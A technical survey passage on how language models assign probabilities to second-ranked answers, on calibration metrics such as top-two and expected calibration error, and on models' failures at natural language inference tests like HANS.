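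Tomov and colleagues later tested repeated prompting on six versions of small open-weight models and found that it did little better than entropy when questions had several answers. They estimated the true distribution of answers to each question by counting how often English Wikipedia supported each one. For example, when the question asked for the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna. The scores below show how well each measure ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover the six models.

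| Measure | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several (468 questions) | Several (2,553 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, with answers grouped by meaning | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Highest answer probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Repeated prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |

However, these scores do not measure whether the models answered correctly. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong on the *Frozen* question, but it counts as having high epistemic uncertainty because its probabilities differ from the Wikipedia counts. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues instead tested the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Repeated prompting may therefore still help catch errors, even if it cannot show how closely a model's probabilities match how often each answer appears in a large collection of text.

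### When several options are correct

A well-informed model doesn't have to divide its probability evenly among several right answers. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three decision models, which return probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text. The models were Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI.

In one example, the question is whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, and the instruction is to choose every passage that supports the answer. Two of the ten passages give the players' dates of birth, and both are needed. All three models gave Rubin's passage a probability of at least 0.93 and Sharapova's at most 0.07.

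This pattern was common across three datasets on choosing software tools, supporting passages and violated articles of a human rights convention. The average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities of correct options was 55 to 74 percentage points. Every correct option still ranked above every distractor in 52% to 85% of lists. But in 28% to 50% of those lists, at least one correct option had a lower probability than an even split over all the options would give it.

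Munot also replaced the options with five copies of the same correct option that differed only in a random name. The table gives the results for the supporting passages, with gaps in percentage points. The last two columns show the average probability of the lower-ranked correct passage before and after Munot removed the higher-ranked one.

| Model | Gap between two correct passages | Gap across identical copies | Second passage, full list | Second passage, first removed |
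|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 60 | 26 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Liquid d1 | 55 | 69 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 57 | 75 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose the first of the identical passages 98% of the time. This is a sensible way to pick one option when all are equally good, but it means the margin can't be used to compare their correctness. It also makes it hard to select all the correct options with a probability cut-off. The best cut-offs for the three datasets were between 0.02 and 0.08, and they selected exactly the right set in only 34% to 64% of cases.

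Asking about each option separately removes the competition between them, but it usually selected the right set less often than a cut-off on the full list did. The answers also depended on the wording. The models gave "yes" a probability of 0.14 or less when Munot asked whether Sharapova's passage "supports the answer", but 0.52 to 0.96 when the question was whether the passage had information that answers part of the question.

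Models that write their answers as text show a similar pattern. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, had Llama 3 models list every label that applied to a text, such as the emotions in a tweet. They recorded the probabilities of all the labels each time the model wrote one. If these probabilities also ranked the labels the model had yet to write, the model should usually write the second-ranked label next.

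On the tweets, the next label differed from the second-ranked one in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. Across four datasets, when a model skipped the second-ranked label, it never wrote that label later in 57% to 100% of cases. The label it wrote instead often had a probability close to zero one step earlier.

Some of these runners-up may have been alternatives to the first label rather than additions to it. If a model splits its probability between "joy" and "optimism" as alternatives, it might not add the second after writing the first. The study also covers only one family of models, which newer models have since surpassed. But it shows that the probabilities at the first step poorly predicted the full list those models wrote.

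### What a small second probability does not show

A second answer with a small probability can still be correct. Sharapova's passage was correct and necessary, yet it received 0.07 or less. The second answer can also be as good as the first, since identical passages had gaps of up to 75 points on average. The model may even give that answer later, as the Llama models often wrote labels that had started near zero. The first answer may still be fragile when its probability is high, as the harp was at 0.936.

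Removing the first answer and asking again only partly solves the problem. The probability of the second correct passage then rose to between 0.60 and 0.68, but at least one remaining passage had to gain probability because the total must be one. When Munot removed both correct passages, the highest-ranked distractor averaged a probability of 0.61 to 0.67. Adding "none of the above" helped on those lists, where the models chose it 79% to 88% of the time. On the human rights cases, they chose it only 7% to 37% of the time when no listed article had been violated.

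## Can the probability a model gives its second answer be trusted?

A probability of 0.35 on a second answer is useful only if second answers with probabilities near 0.35 are right about 35% of the time. Most calibration studies do not check this. Lane (2025) covers 82 measures in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* and notes that the most common kind of calibration considers only the first answer. A model can be well calibrated in that sense while the rest of its probabilities are badly wrong.

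### The first answer, the second answer and the two together

Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks Using Splines*, define calibration for an answer at any rank and for the top few answers together. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the probabilities of the first-ranked and second-ranked answers. The second answer is calibrated if, for every value $q$,

$$P(\text{second answer correct} \mid p_2 = q) = q$$

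The definition for the first answer is the same with $p_1$. The top two together are calibrated if

$$P(\text{first or second answer correct} \mid p_1 + p_2 = q) = q$$

Suppose a model reports 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on every three-option question, with these results.

| | Probability reported | How often correct |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.6 | 60% |
| Second answer | 0.3 | 10% |
| Third answer | 0.1 | 30% |
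| First two together | 0.9 | 70% |

Although the first answer is perfectly calibrated, someone who reads the top two and ignores the third expects to miss the correct answer one time in ten but misses it three times in ten. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a physician, who may care a great deal about the second or third most likely disease.

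The reverse can also happen. If the three answers were right 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, the top two would together be right 90% of the time, matching their combined probability, but the first answer's probability would be ten points too high and the second's ten points too low.

It isn't even enough for the first and second answers each to be calibrated. Suppose half the questions on a test are of kind X and half are of kind Y.

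| | Probabilities reported | How often each is correct | Top two claim | Top two deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind X | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 70%, 30%, 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Kind Y | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 85% | 75% |

Over the whole test, first answers given 0.60 are right 60% of the time, and second answers given 0.30 and 0.25 are right 30% and 25% of the time. First and second answers each pass when checked separately, but the two probabilities add up to the wrong total for both kinds of question. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, use a stricter definition that would catch this. It compares only questions with the same $p_1$ and the same $p_2$, and requires both answers to be right as often as stated. Kind X fails because its first answers are given 0.60 but are right 70% of the time.

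Full calibration, the strictest version, requires that among questions given the same full list of probabilities, each option is right as often as its probability states. *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers* (Rahimi, Mensink and colleagues, 2020) shows that a fully calibrated model is also calibrated at every rank and for the top few answers together. For the top two, if each question has exactly one correct answer, the first and second cannot both be correct, so the chance that one of them is correct is $p_1 + p_2$. This argument does not apply to questions with several right answers, such as the one about the two tennis players. Full calibration is also hard to test because two questions rarely get identical lists.

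### Why top-two accuracy cannot show calibration

Top-two accuracy depends only on the order of the options, which is the same at every temperature, but the probabilities can vary widely. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the first answer's probability $p_1$ approaches 1, and so does $p_1 + p_2$. As $T$ grows, the probability of each of the $n$ options approaches $1/n$, so $p_1 + p_2$ approaches $2/n$.

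Suppose a model gives the same probabilities as in the planet question (0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05) on every question in a test, and its top-two accuracy is 80%.

| Temperature | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_1 + p_2$ | Top-two accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 80% |

The top two answers get too much probability in the first row and too little in the last, but the score is the same in all three rows.

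A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always reports how common each class is. On a four-option test with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters, a program that gives every option a probability of 0.25 is perfectly calibrated, even though it has no knowledge of the subject.

### Comparing the score with the claim

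Top-two accuracy becomes a test of calibration once the tester also records $p_1 + p_2$ for each question. If the top two are calibrated, then over $N$ questions we should expect

$$A_2 \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_{1,i} + p_{2,i})$$

The model that always reports 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 claims 90% on average and scores 70%, so it fails by 20 points. Some difference will arise by chance. If $q_i$ is the total claimed on question $i$, the standard error for a calibrated model is

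$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(1 - q_i)}$$

If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to its answer on each of 200 questions, the standard error of its accuracy is about 2.1 percentage points, assuming those probabilities are right and the questions are independent. A gap of three points between the stated probability and the measured accuracy could be chance, but a gap of 20 points is far too large to be.

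A model can pass this check without being calibrated. On the test with kinds X and Y, the average of $p_1 + p_2$ and the top-two accuracy are both 87.5%, because the errors on the two kinds cancel. Adjusting the temperature can also make a model pass. The average of $p_1 + p_2$ moves smoothly between $2/n$ and 1 as the temperature changes, so almost any model that beats chance will pass at some temperature. A tester who picks the temperature to make the model pass should rerun the check on different questions, and even then a pass only shows that the average is right.

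Gupta and colleagues' own measure is stricter. Applied to the top two, it works like this:

1. Sort the questions from the lowest $p_1 + p_2$ to the highest.
2. Go through them in order, keeping one running total of the probability claimed and another of the questions on which either answer is correct.
3. Divide both totals by $N$ at each step, and report the largest gap between them.

The gap after the last question is what the simple check measures. On the mixed test, the kind Y questions come first. After them, the claimed total is 0.425 and the correct total is 0.375, so the measure gives a gap of five points, even though the gap has closed by the end. The same procedure works for the second answer alone, using $p_2$.

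### Calibration error and small probabilities

Most papers report expected calibration error instead. The tester sorts probabilities into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of those answers that were correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \left|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of probabilities in bin $b$, and $N$ is the number in all bins. Suppose one bin has 60 answers with an average probability of 0.95, and 80% of them are correct. Another has 40 answers with an average probability of 0.65, and 60% of them are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11.

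The usual version of calibration error includes only first answers, so it can leave out second answers with probabilities of up to 49.9%, as Nixon and colleagues point out. Putting every option into the bins would include second answers, but most options have low probabilities, and these dilute the result. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to its first answer and 0.01 to each of the other three, and the first answer is right 67% of the time and the others 11% each. The error for first answers is 0.30. With all four options included, a quarter of the probabilities are off by 0.30 and the rest by 0.10, so the error is only 0.15.

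If the first answer's probability is too high by $d$ and the other options' probabilities are too low by equal amounts that total $d$, the average absolute error over all $n$ options is $2d/n$. The same overconfidence of 0.30 gives an error of 0.06 with ten options and 0.0006 with a thousand.

Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001, so that the many tiny ones don't dominate the calibration error. But a threshold of 0.01 would also remove second answers that the model gave a probability of 0.005 and that were right 11% of the time. Computing a separate calibration error for each rank keeps those answers in.

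Opposite errors in the same bin can also cancel. If half the answers in a bin have a probability of 0.72 and are right 50% of the time, and the other half have a probability of 0.78 and are always right, the average probability and the accuracy are both 75%, so the bin's error is zero.

On small tests, by contrast, the measure is too high. The accuracy of five answers can be 60% or 80% but not 70%, so a bin of five answers at 0.70 has a gap of at least ten points even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Sun and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 100 business ethics questions, using the confidence each model stated in its answer. The usual calculation with 20 bins gave errors of 13.9%, 9.0% and 7.2% for three of the models, but under Sun and colleagues' method none of the three was significantly miscalibrated. The $p_1 + p_2$ check doesn't have this upward bias if the tester keeps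 the sign of the difference.

### What instruction tuning does to the probabilities

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open-weight models on MMLU before and after instruction tuning. In this comparison, the tuned versions were also given a chat-style prompt.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
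| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated, as described for Qwen3 4B. Most of the loss in calibration came from the tuning, not the chat format. Gemma 3 4B's calibration error was already 0.38 after tuning with the plain prompt, and the chat format raised it to 0.42. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) suggest that models trained on human feedback become worse calibrated because the training rewards putting probability on the preferred answer instead of matching how often each answer is right.

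Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe these errors as covering all four options, but the Gemma 3 4B figure looks like an error for first answers only. A model that was almost certain of its first answer every time and right 58% of the time would have an error of about 0.42 on first answers and about 0.21 over all four options. With ten bins, the highest possible error over four options at that accuracy is about 0.41. The calculation probably left out the other three options, at least in this table. The harm from tuning is clear either way, but if those options were left out, the table does not directly measure second answers.

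If the error is for first answers, it still implies that the tuned Gemma 3 4B gives nearly all its probability to its first choice and almost none to its second. Yet the first choice is wrong on 42% of the questions. Even random second choices would be right on a third of those, or 14% of the whole test, despite having a stated probability near zero. For small tuned models like this one, the second probability is probably far too low, even if the ranking is still useful.

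### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

A tester can also ask a model how confident it is in a particular answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this for each of the four options, presenting it both as the model's own reply and as part of the user's message. Average confidence was higher when the option was presented as the model's own reply, on all three of their confidence measures.

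| Measure of confidence | Six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | +15.8 points | +7.6 points |
| Percentage stated by the model | +18.1 points | +11.2 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 points | +22.2 points |

Calibration was also worse for the "own" replies. Some wrong options got a confidence near zero when the user supplied them but up to 60% when the model appeared to have given them. The size of the effect varied, and for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU it was under three points on the last two measures.

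The researchers inserted all four options as replies, so the models had not necessarily chosen these answers. The experiment therefore shows the effect of how a conversation presents an answer, not that a model can recognise its own work.

This matters when comparing a first answer with a second, because presentation alone could widen the gap between them by 15 points or more if the first appears as the model's reply and the second as the user's suggestion. Both answers should appear in the same form. The researchers recommend putting them in the user's message, which gave better calibration. Only one of the four options can be correct, so the confidences should total 100%, but even when the user supplied the options, the total averaged 135% to 243%, depending on the measure. It averaged 198% to 315% when the model appeared to have supplied them.

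### Asking for two guesses with probabilities

Another approach is to ask the model for two guesses and a probability for each in a single reply. Tian and colleagues tested this in 2023 on models that included GPT-4, taking the guess with the higher probability as the model's answer. They had reason to expect an improvement because psychologists have found that people become less overconfident when they consider how they might be wrong. The table shows GPT-4's calibration error on trivia, school science and common misconceptions.

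| Questions | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.350 | 0.315 | 0.198 |

(Tian and colleagues describe their error as using squared gaps, so these figures may not be comparable with those from other studies.)

More guesses helped on the two sets where GPT-4 was overconfident, but not on trivia, where it was already well calibrated. On the science questions, the extra guesses seem to have helped mainly by lowering GPT-4's confidence, which became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling the one-guess confidences with a single temperature fitted to the data cut the error on the science questions to 0.084, a bigger improvement than a second guess gave.

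*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) added a third request, which was for the model to list the possible answers, including "None of the above" on open questions, with probabilities that sum to one. The table gives the average calibration error on three multiple-choice tests, two medical and one general.

| Model | One guess | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
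| Qwen3 4B | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.171 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 |

A separate comparison suggests that naming more alternatives does little to reduce the error. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B had an error of 0.230 with two guesses, 0.233 with four and 0.216 with a guess for every option. Requiring the probabilities to sum to one reduced the error to 0.091. When the model assigns each guess a probability separately, the probabilities can contradict each other. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the probabilities of two competing guesses add up to 110%.

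Wang and colleagues believe that the sum rule makes the model reason more carefully about the alternatives, but some of the benefit comes simply from having probabilities that add up to one. When they dropped the rule and instead divided each probability by the total, the average multiple-choice error fell further, to 0.145 for Qwen3 4B and 0.109 for GPT-4.1. But on open questions, this division made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the model's own allocation seems to contain some extra information.

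### Where naming alternatives does not help

Lowering a model's confidence helps only if the model was overconfident. GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the questions correctly on MedQA, the easier of the two medical tests. Its calibration error there was 0.053 when it gave one guess and 0.073 when it gave a full distribution. Overconfidence can't account for all of the 0.073, because the average confidence of a model that is right 94% of the time can exceed its accuracy by at most 0.06, so some of its answers must have had probabilities that were too low. DeepSeek-V3's error on the same test rose from 0.029 to 0.096.

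On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, Qwen3 4B's accuracy fell from 73.4% with one guess to 68.4% with two and 67.0% with a distribution. Its calibration error rose from 0.239 to 0.281 and 0.305. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a worked solution leads to one result and leaves few plausible alternatives to list.

Training recovered most of this loss. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many replies and learns from a score for each. The reward was

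$$r = y - (c - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 0.5, they earn 0.75 and −0.25. For an answer with an even chance of being right, stating 0.9 earns 0.09 on average and stating 0.5 earns 0.25. In the version that asked for a full distribution, any reply whose probabilities did not sum to one earned −1.

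After training on mathematics problems, accuracy on the olympiad set was between 73% and 74% for all three requests, and the error was about 0.20 when the request was for two guesses or a distribution. In the main experiments, training reduced Qwen3 4B's average error on open questions from 0.570 to 0.153 with two guesses and from 0.331 to 0.093 with a distribution.

However, all these errors concern the answer with the highest probability. The models also had to state a probability for their second guess, but the calibration scores left it out. Wang and colleagues did one test of the whole distribution, adding up the squared errors over all the options, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. An even split over $n$ options always scores $1 - 1/n$, which is less than 1. Qwen3 4B scored 0.39 on MedQA and 0.45 on MMLU-Pro, but 1.19 on MedXpertQA, the harder medical test, where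 it would have done better by giving every option the same probability. Reinforcement learning improved that score only to 1.12, perhaps because the reward used the confidence in the final answer but not the probabilities of the other options.

Less extreme probabilities may also respond less to evidence. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short scene and asked how likely a statement about it was, then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely and asked again. The models gave either one probability or five weighted estimates of it, which Jhang averaged. This differs from asking for five answers because all five estimates were for the same statement. The table shows how often the reported probability was at most 5% or at least 95%, and how far it moved in the right direction after the new sentence.

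| Model | Extreme reports, one estimate | Extreme reports, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

Extreme reports became rarer in all 15 model set-ups that Jhang tested. The two small models also became much less sensitive to the new sentence, while GPT-6.1 Sol lost little sensitivity. Averaging caused some of this loss, since using only the highest-weighted estimate preserved more of the response to the new sentence in 14 of the 15 set-ups. The scenes have no known true probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether one estimate or five was better calibrated.

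## Can language models tell what follows from what does not?

People who use a language model to check a summary against its source, or to answer questions from a rulebook, need it to reject statements that the text does not support. Models from 2018 and 2019 rarely did so when the statement reused words from the text. Later models have made other mistakes, such as accepting a statement because it matched what they had learned in training, or when the text mentioned it only as a hope or a rumour.

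### Building a non-entailment test

Such a test is built from matched pairs of items that share their words but have different answers. McCoy and colleagues give this example in their paper on HANS.

| Text | Statement | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Yes |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | No |

The two texts contain the same words, and the statement is identical. A program that only checks for shared words has to give both rows the same answer, so it will get one wrong.

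For each of its three shortcuts, HANS has five templates that produce statements that follow and five that produce statements that do not. Each template supplies 1,000 items. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any order, to keep a model from succeeding just by rejecting absurd sentences such as "The book read the student." They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the relevant kinds of sentence in the models' training data.

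The tester then reports accuracy for each class, because a program that always says "it follows" would still score 50% overall.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Accuracy by class exposes a habit of accepting statements, but it does not show how well the model could separate the two classes without that habit. Signal detection theory, which also predicts second choices, gives each of these its own number. Let $H$ be the share of entailed statements that the model accepts and $F$ the share of non-entailed statements that it accepts. Sensitivity, $d'$, and response bias, $c$, are

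$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity is zero if the model accepts both kinds of statement equally often. A negative $c$ means the model tends to accept statements, and a positive $c$ means it tends to reject them.

In one group of HANS items, the statement appears in the text as a complete clause. For example, "The actor slept" does not follow from "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." BERT, a Google model from 2018, got 99% of the entailed items in this group right but only 20% of the others, so $H$ is 0.99 and $F$ is 0.80. (These figures are for a version trained with neutral and contradiction merged into one label.) The corresponding $z$ values are 2.33 and 0.84. Their difference, $d'$, is 1.48, and half their sum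 with the sign reversed, $c$, is −1.58.

| | $H$ | $F$ | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, clause items | 99% | 80% | 59.5% | 1.48 | −1.58 |
| Crowd workers, all of HANS | 75% | 23% | 76% | 1.41 | 0.03 |

BERT's sensitivity on these items was close to that of the crowd workers on the whole test, and nearly all of the difference in accuracy comes from its bias. With the same sensitivity and no bias, it would have scored about 77% on each class. This estimate is rough, because rounding a rate near 100% can change $z$ a lot, and any $d'$ from about 1.3 to 1.7 would fit the published figures. BERT did much worse on items where the statement rearranges words from the text. On those items it accepted 98% of the entailed statements and 96% of the others, which gives a $d'$ of 0.3, so removing the bias would have helped very little.

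### Shared words, 2018 to 2019

In work that predates HANS, McCoy and Linzen tested whether models follow a single rule, that a sentence entails any run of words inside it. They assembled their sentences from pieces of MNLI, a collection of nearly 400,000 training pairs from many kinds of English text, so that the models would already know all the words and constructions. In one pair, the text is "The Knights believed the story was awful" and the statement is "The Knights believed the story". They generated 200 such pairs, showed each to three crowd workers, and kept the 88 that two workers found sensible and not entailed.

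Five neural networks trained on MNLI scored 61% to 75% on ordinary MNLI items, where chance was 33%, but only 3% to 24% on the new pairs, where chance was 50%. The correct answers on the new pairs were mostly lucky, because they tended to come from texts with a negation word, such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance". When McCoy and Linzen removed those words, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%.

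None of the 88 statements followed from its text, so a program that rejected every one would have scored 100%. HANS avoided this problem by including entailed items too. The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested accepted almost everything, so they got nearly all the entailed items right but, in most cases, less than 10% of the others. BERT had scored 84% on MNLI, yet it always classified "The doctor saw the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer saw the doctor".

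The training data mostly supported this shortcut. In MNLI, 2,158 training pairs fit the rule that a text entails any statement made from its words, and only 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation word in the text but not in the statement, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut based on negation. When the researchers added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS.

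Extra training could also replace one bias with another. In one run, every passive sentence in the added data was paired with a statement it did not entail. BERT then scored 0% on passive sentences paired with statements they did entail, perhaps because it had learned that a passive sentence never entails anything.

Crowd workers find HANS hard too. They scored 76% on it, while similar workers in another study scored 92% on MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The crowd workers made about as many mistakes on entailed items as on non-entailed ones, which suggests that they were not using the models' shortcuts.

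### Statements a model already believes

Larger models brought a different problem, since they had read enough to have a view on many statements before seeing the text. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, measured the effect in three steps:

1. Ask the model whether the statement on its own is true, false or unknown.
2. Replace the verb phrase in the text with a random one, so that the statement almost certainly no longer follows.
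3. Compare how often the model still answers "entailment" for statements it called true and for the rest.

"George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. In tests with such replacements, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were respectively 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly judge that a statement followed if they had already called it true. On manual inspection, 9.6% of the altered pairs turned out to be real entailments, so a few of these answers were probably correct.

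Background knowledge is appropriate in this task when it connects the text to the statement, as geography does in the earlier example about Algerians in Paris. Knowing that George Bush was a Texas politician does not connect the statement to where he lived.

The models seem to have used names to retrieve this memorised information. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailed statements with their original names, 55.3% after the researchers substituted other well-known names of the same type, and 66.5% with obscure names. The substitutions did not change the entailments, since any country that exports tons of rice exports rice. Instructing the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

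McKenna and colleagues found a second bias that does not depend on names. The models were more likely to wrongly accept a statement if its verb phrase was more common in English than the text's. Common words are often more general, and a specific claim usually entails a general one (anyone who sprints also runs), so favoring common phrases often gives the right answer. With names hidden, this bias made wrong acceptances 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely.

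These biases can make ordinary test scores misleading. On a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where its belief about the statement favored the right answer, and 10.8 on pairs where it favored the wrong one. A single value of $c$ for the whole test would hide this difference, because the model accepts some statements more readily than others.

### Hopes, rumours and guesses

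A sentence can mention an event without implying that it happened. If someone imagined that a balloon hit a light post, it does not follow that something hit a light post. Linguists call verbs such as "imagine", "hope" and "suspect" non-factive, unlike factive verbs such as "realise", which imply that the event happened.

*Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2023) tested whether models can tell what follows from very easy statements. For example, the statement that Crown Princess Mary of Denmark has given birth entails that someone has given birth, but putting "I hope" in front of it removes the entailment. The table shows how often people and models answered "entailment" in each case.

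| | Plain text (should be 100%) | After a non-factive verb (should be 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 53% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 2 70B | 31% | 30% |

GPT-4 had a perfect score on the plain texts, but its answers barely changed when a non-factive verb was added. Llama 2 had the best score of the four models on the non-factive texts, correctly answering "neutral" 65% of the time, but it answered "neutral" nearly as often on the plain texts, where that was wrong. Neither model could tell the two kinds of text apart, and they differed mainly in which answer they favored. GPT-4 did better when the statement used a more general term than the text, such as "pansies" for "blue and purple pansies". It accepted 70% of those statements after plain texts and 44% after non-factive verbs.

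The models made similar errors with adverbs such as "allegedly" and "supposedly". People always recognized that "Mike allegedly worked all night" leaves open whether he did. GPT-4 answered such items correctly in 38% of cases, down from 70% for an earlier version, and the other models in the table did so in less than 10%. When asked to reason step by step, ChatGPT answered "neutral" more often after both non-factive verbs, where that was correct, and factive verbs, where it was often wrong.

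### Reading entailment from sentence probabilities

All of these tests prompt a model for a judgement, so they measure its answering habits as well as its knowledge. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead looked for entailment in the probabilities that models give to pairs of sentences.

They started from a theory that Merrill and two other colleagues had published in 2022, which assumes that speakers avoid redundancy. After "I have two cats", a speaker is unlikely to add "I have a cat", because the listener already knows it. The theory says that someone who has just said $x$ will say $y$ next with a probability that rises with the information $i$ that $y$ adds, and falls with its cost $c$, such as its length:

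$$p(y \mid x) \propto e^{\,i(y \mid x) - c(y)}$$

(This $c$ is unrelated to response bias.) From this they derived a score for whether $x$ entails $y$, where $\$$ marks the end of the text:

$$\hat{E}(x,y) = \log p(xy) - \log p(x\$) - \log p(yy) + \log p(y\$)$$

The first two terms compare saying $y$ after $x$ with stopping after $x$, which depends on both the information in $y$ and its cost. The last two terms make the same comparison with $y$ in place of $x$, so that $y$ is repeated. Repeating a sentence adds no information, so this second comparison depends only on the cost. Subtracting it from the first leaves the information that $y$ adds to $x$. If $x$ entails $y$, the score should be about zero. The next table uses invented numbers for the text "I have two cats".

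| Next sentence | How likely after the text, relative to stopping | How likely after itself, relative to stopping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have a cat. | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| One is orange. | 0.05 | 0.001 | 3.9 |

Merrill and colleagues calculated the score for four large collections of entailment pairs, using models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 70B. The score separated entailed statements from non-entailed ones better than chance, though far from perfectly. Models that were better at predicting text generally separated them better. Contrary to the theory, entailed statements had higher scores than non-entailed ones, meaning that the models assigned them a higher probability as the next sentence. The predicted direction held mainly for artificial items about "and" and "or", and for most models on items about numbers.

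People evidently repeat themselves more than the theory predicts. The researchers took runs of six sentences from books, news, reviews and other sources, and checked whether the first five entailed the sixth. They did in 0.24% to 1.88% of cases, depending on the source. For a speaker who always avoided redundancy, the rate would be less than about 0.005%. Some of the entailed sentences repeated a point for emphasis, as when a reviewer complained of a lemon in a beer and then added "Not an orange- a lemon." Others summed up a complaint or stated the conclusion of an argument.

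Repetition for emphasis did not seem to explain the reversal, because a version of the score that allowed for it was also reversed. Merrill and colleagues think explanations are a more likely cause, since a speaker who has just given the reasons for a conclusion often goes on to state it. They also note that consistent errors in the models' probabilities could produce the same pattern. Either way, a model learns something about entailment from predicting text, but it won't necessarily answer correctly when asked whether a statement follows.

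### What still goes wrong

In studies from 2025 and 2026, models fail mostly on neutral statements, which the text neither entails nor contradicts. The older problem, in which models answered "entailment" because two sentences shared words, seems to have faded. Basmov and colleagues tried part of HANS on ChatGPT in 2023 and found that shared words did little to bias it towards "entailment". In a 2025 NAACL paper, Madaan and colleagues ran all of HANS and four other inference tests on six models without instruction tuning. The models generally did poorly with no examples in the prompt and much better with even one. But the paper gives only overall accuracy on HANS, so we can't tell whether the remaining errors were on the non-entailed items.

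The hardest of the five tests was ANLI, which uses pairs that people wrote specifically to fool models. No model exceeded 70% on it. On MNLI, people often disagree about the items that the best model got "wrong".

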